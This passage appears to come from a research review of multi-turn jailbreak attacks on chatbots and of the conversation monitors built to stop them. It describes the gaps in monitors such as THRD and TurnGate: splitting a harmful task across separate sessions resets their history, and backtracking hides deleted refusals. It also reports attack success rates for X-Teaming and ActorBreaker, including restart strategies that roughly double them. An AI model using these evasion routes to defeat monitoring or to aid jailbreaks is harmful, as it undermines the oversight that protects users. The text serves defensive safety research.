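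The rule that one refusal ends the conversation makes false alarms more expensive than the table suggests. If a monitor wrongly refused 2% of harmless messages, independently each time, the chance of losing a 20-message conversation at some point would be

1 - 0.98^20 ≈ 33%

Ma and colleagues accept losing some conversations in services where missing an attack is worse, but XSTest cannot measure this loss because it tests each prompt separately.

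THRD also checks each reply only after sending it. If the chatbot names the forger in its fourth reply, that check can affect only the fifth turn. Ma and colleagues argue that one partly helpful reply rarely completes an attack. In *One Turn Too Late*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed their monitor, TurnGate, to avoid checking too late. It reads the conversation and the chatbot's next reply before it is sent, and aims to block at the earliest turn where that reply, added to everything before it, would be enough to enable harm. The chatbot could discuss the sister's debts and the date of the will, but TurnGate should stop the answer that completes the solution.

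Under this goal, blocking too early and blocking too late are both errors. The published data reflect this, with 400 harmless and 400 harmful samples and 20 simulated conversations for each.

TurnGate's original training credited each pass-or-block decision with all later rewards in the conversation. When Wei, Lee and Erichson gave each decision only its own reward, performance barely changed after they adjusted the threshold for blocking. Even if a monitor needs to read the whole conversation, it may not need to be trained on later rewards.

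*Cognitive Firewall* (2026) argues against monitors that reduce a conversation to one score. An average, for example, is the same for ratings of 1, 1, 1 and 5 as for four ratings of 2, although only the first conversation contains an obviously dangerous message. The paper instead proposes separate checks on intent, context, consistency and the finished reply, any of which can block the chatbot. Adding checks leaves attackers fewer ways through but makes false alarms more likely.

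Some defences disrupt the attacker's search instead. *D-Judge* rewrites the chatbot's replies, keeping their meaning, so that the attacker's judge scores the attack's progress incorrectly. This could hinder Crescendo, Tempest and X-Teaming, which all use such scores to choose their next move. It should do much less against the Contextual Interaction Attack, whose questions are written in advance. If *D-Judge* stopped several attacks, that would show that they search in similar ways, but not that they exploit the same weakness in the chatbot.

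### What the monitor never receives

A monitor can only judge the messages it receives. When an attacker splits a task over separate sessions, THRD starts each one with no history, so h and s return to zero and the permanent refusal no longer applies. TurnGate would have the same problem if it received one session at a time, because no reply would complete the harmful answer within that session.

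Backtracking creates a smaller gap, because a monitor that read only the remaining conversation would miss the deleted refusals. The service could close this gap by keeping its own record of deleted messages.

In their 2026 review, Li and colleagues recommend that monitors keep links between related conversations and add to their risk estimate as new messages arrive. They also want researchers to state how much a monitor can observe and the earliest point at which the harmful aim becomes identifiable. That would make results easier to compare, since reading one session and linking a month of sessions are different tasks.

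### Success rates on models from 2026

In October 2026, Wei, Lee and Erichson ran X-Teaming and ActorBreaker (formerly ActorAttack) on six models with the same 159 HarmBench requests. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the attacks and GPT-4o judged the replies. Each attack had five turns at first. If it failed, it got up to five more, either continuing the same conversation or restarting from its best point with only the recent messages needed to get back there.

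| Target model | X-Teaming, five turns | X-Teaming, continued | X-Teaming, restarted | ActorBreaker, five turns | ActorBreaker, restarted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 33.9% | 8.2% | 24.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 25.8% | 13.2% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 42.8% | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 63.5% | 26.4% | 50.3% |
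| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 81.1% | 90.5% | 37.1% | 59.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 90.6% | 95.6% | 32.7% | 60.4% |

Models differ widely. A five-turn X-Teaming attack succeeded on 22 requests to GPT-5.6 Luna and 128 to the older Llama-3.3-70B. But the low rates hold only when the attack stops after five turns. Restarting more than doubled X-Teaming's success on GPT-5.6 Luna and tripled ActorBreaker's. Some of that gain may come from extra tries, because finding the shortest useful history requires replaying parts of the attack.

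The table cannot show whether the models' own refusals or filters around them stopped the failed attacks. This matters because a filter's protection is lost when someone runs the model without it. THRD reduced X-Teaming's success on Qwen2.5-7B from 100% to 4.0% without changing the model, so anyone who downloaded the model and ran it alone would still have the original weakness. Companies that run their own services can keep the filter in place and update it without retraining the model.

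A model might also have a low rate because it refuses too much. Wei, Lee and Erichson tested only harmful requests, so their results don't show whether GPT-5.6 Luna is better than Gemini 3.8 Flash at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones or is just more cautious.

### Repaired or familiar

Some of the evidence suggests a real repair. The six models rank in nearly the same order against both attacks, with GPT-5.6 Luna the most resistant to each. If the models had been defended against only one attack's style, the two rankings would probably differ more. But both attacks had been public for well over a year, and their researchers had publicly released training conversations, so a company could have trained its models on both.

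The attacker model may also have fallen behind the targets. X-Teaming was already using Qwen2.5-32B to write its messages in April 2025. If the targets improve while the attacker stays the same, success rates will fall even if a more capable attacker could still succeed.

Results for Anthropic's models suggest that a model can resist one escalation attack and remain vulnerable to another. In April 2025, Rahman and colleagues reported a 96.2% success rate for X-Teaming on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using up to 50 plans per request. Zhang and colleagues found that X-Teaming hardly ever worked on the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they used a much smaller budget, so the comparison doesn't show how much the model itself had improved. With the same small budget, Crescendo still succeeded on almost a third of requests.

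Tests with stored conversations make it even harder to tell whether a weakness has been fixed or the model has only become familiar with the attacks. *ShallowDefend* (2026) replayed scripted attacks to test its defence and acknowledges that attackers who adapt remain an open problem.

The best evidence on this question comes from Feng and colleagues, who trained a separate attacker against each of four models with stronger safety training. These attackers succeeded about three times as often as Crescendo. The models had become much harder to jailbreak with published programs, but they still gave harmful answers in conversations that those programs had not found. Because each model needed its own attacker, the defences had made attacks take more work even where they had not removed the weakness.
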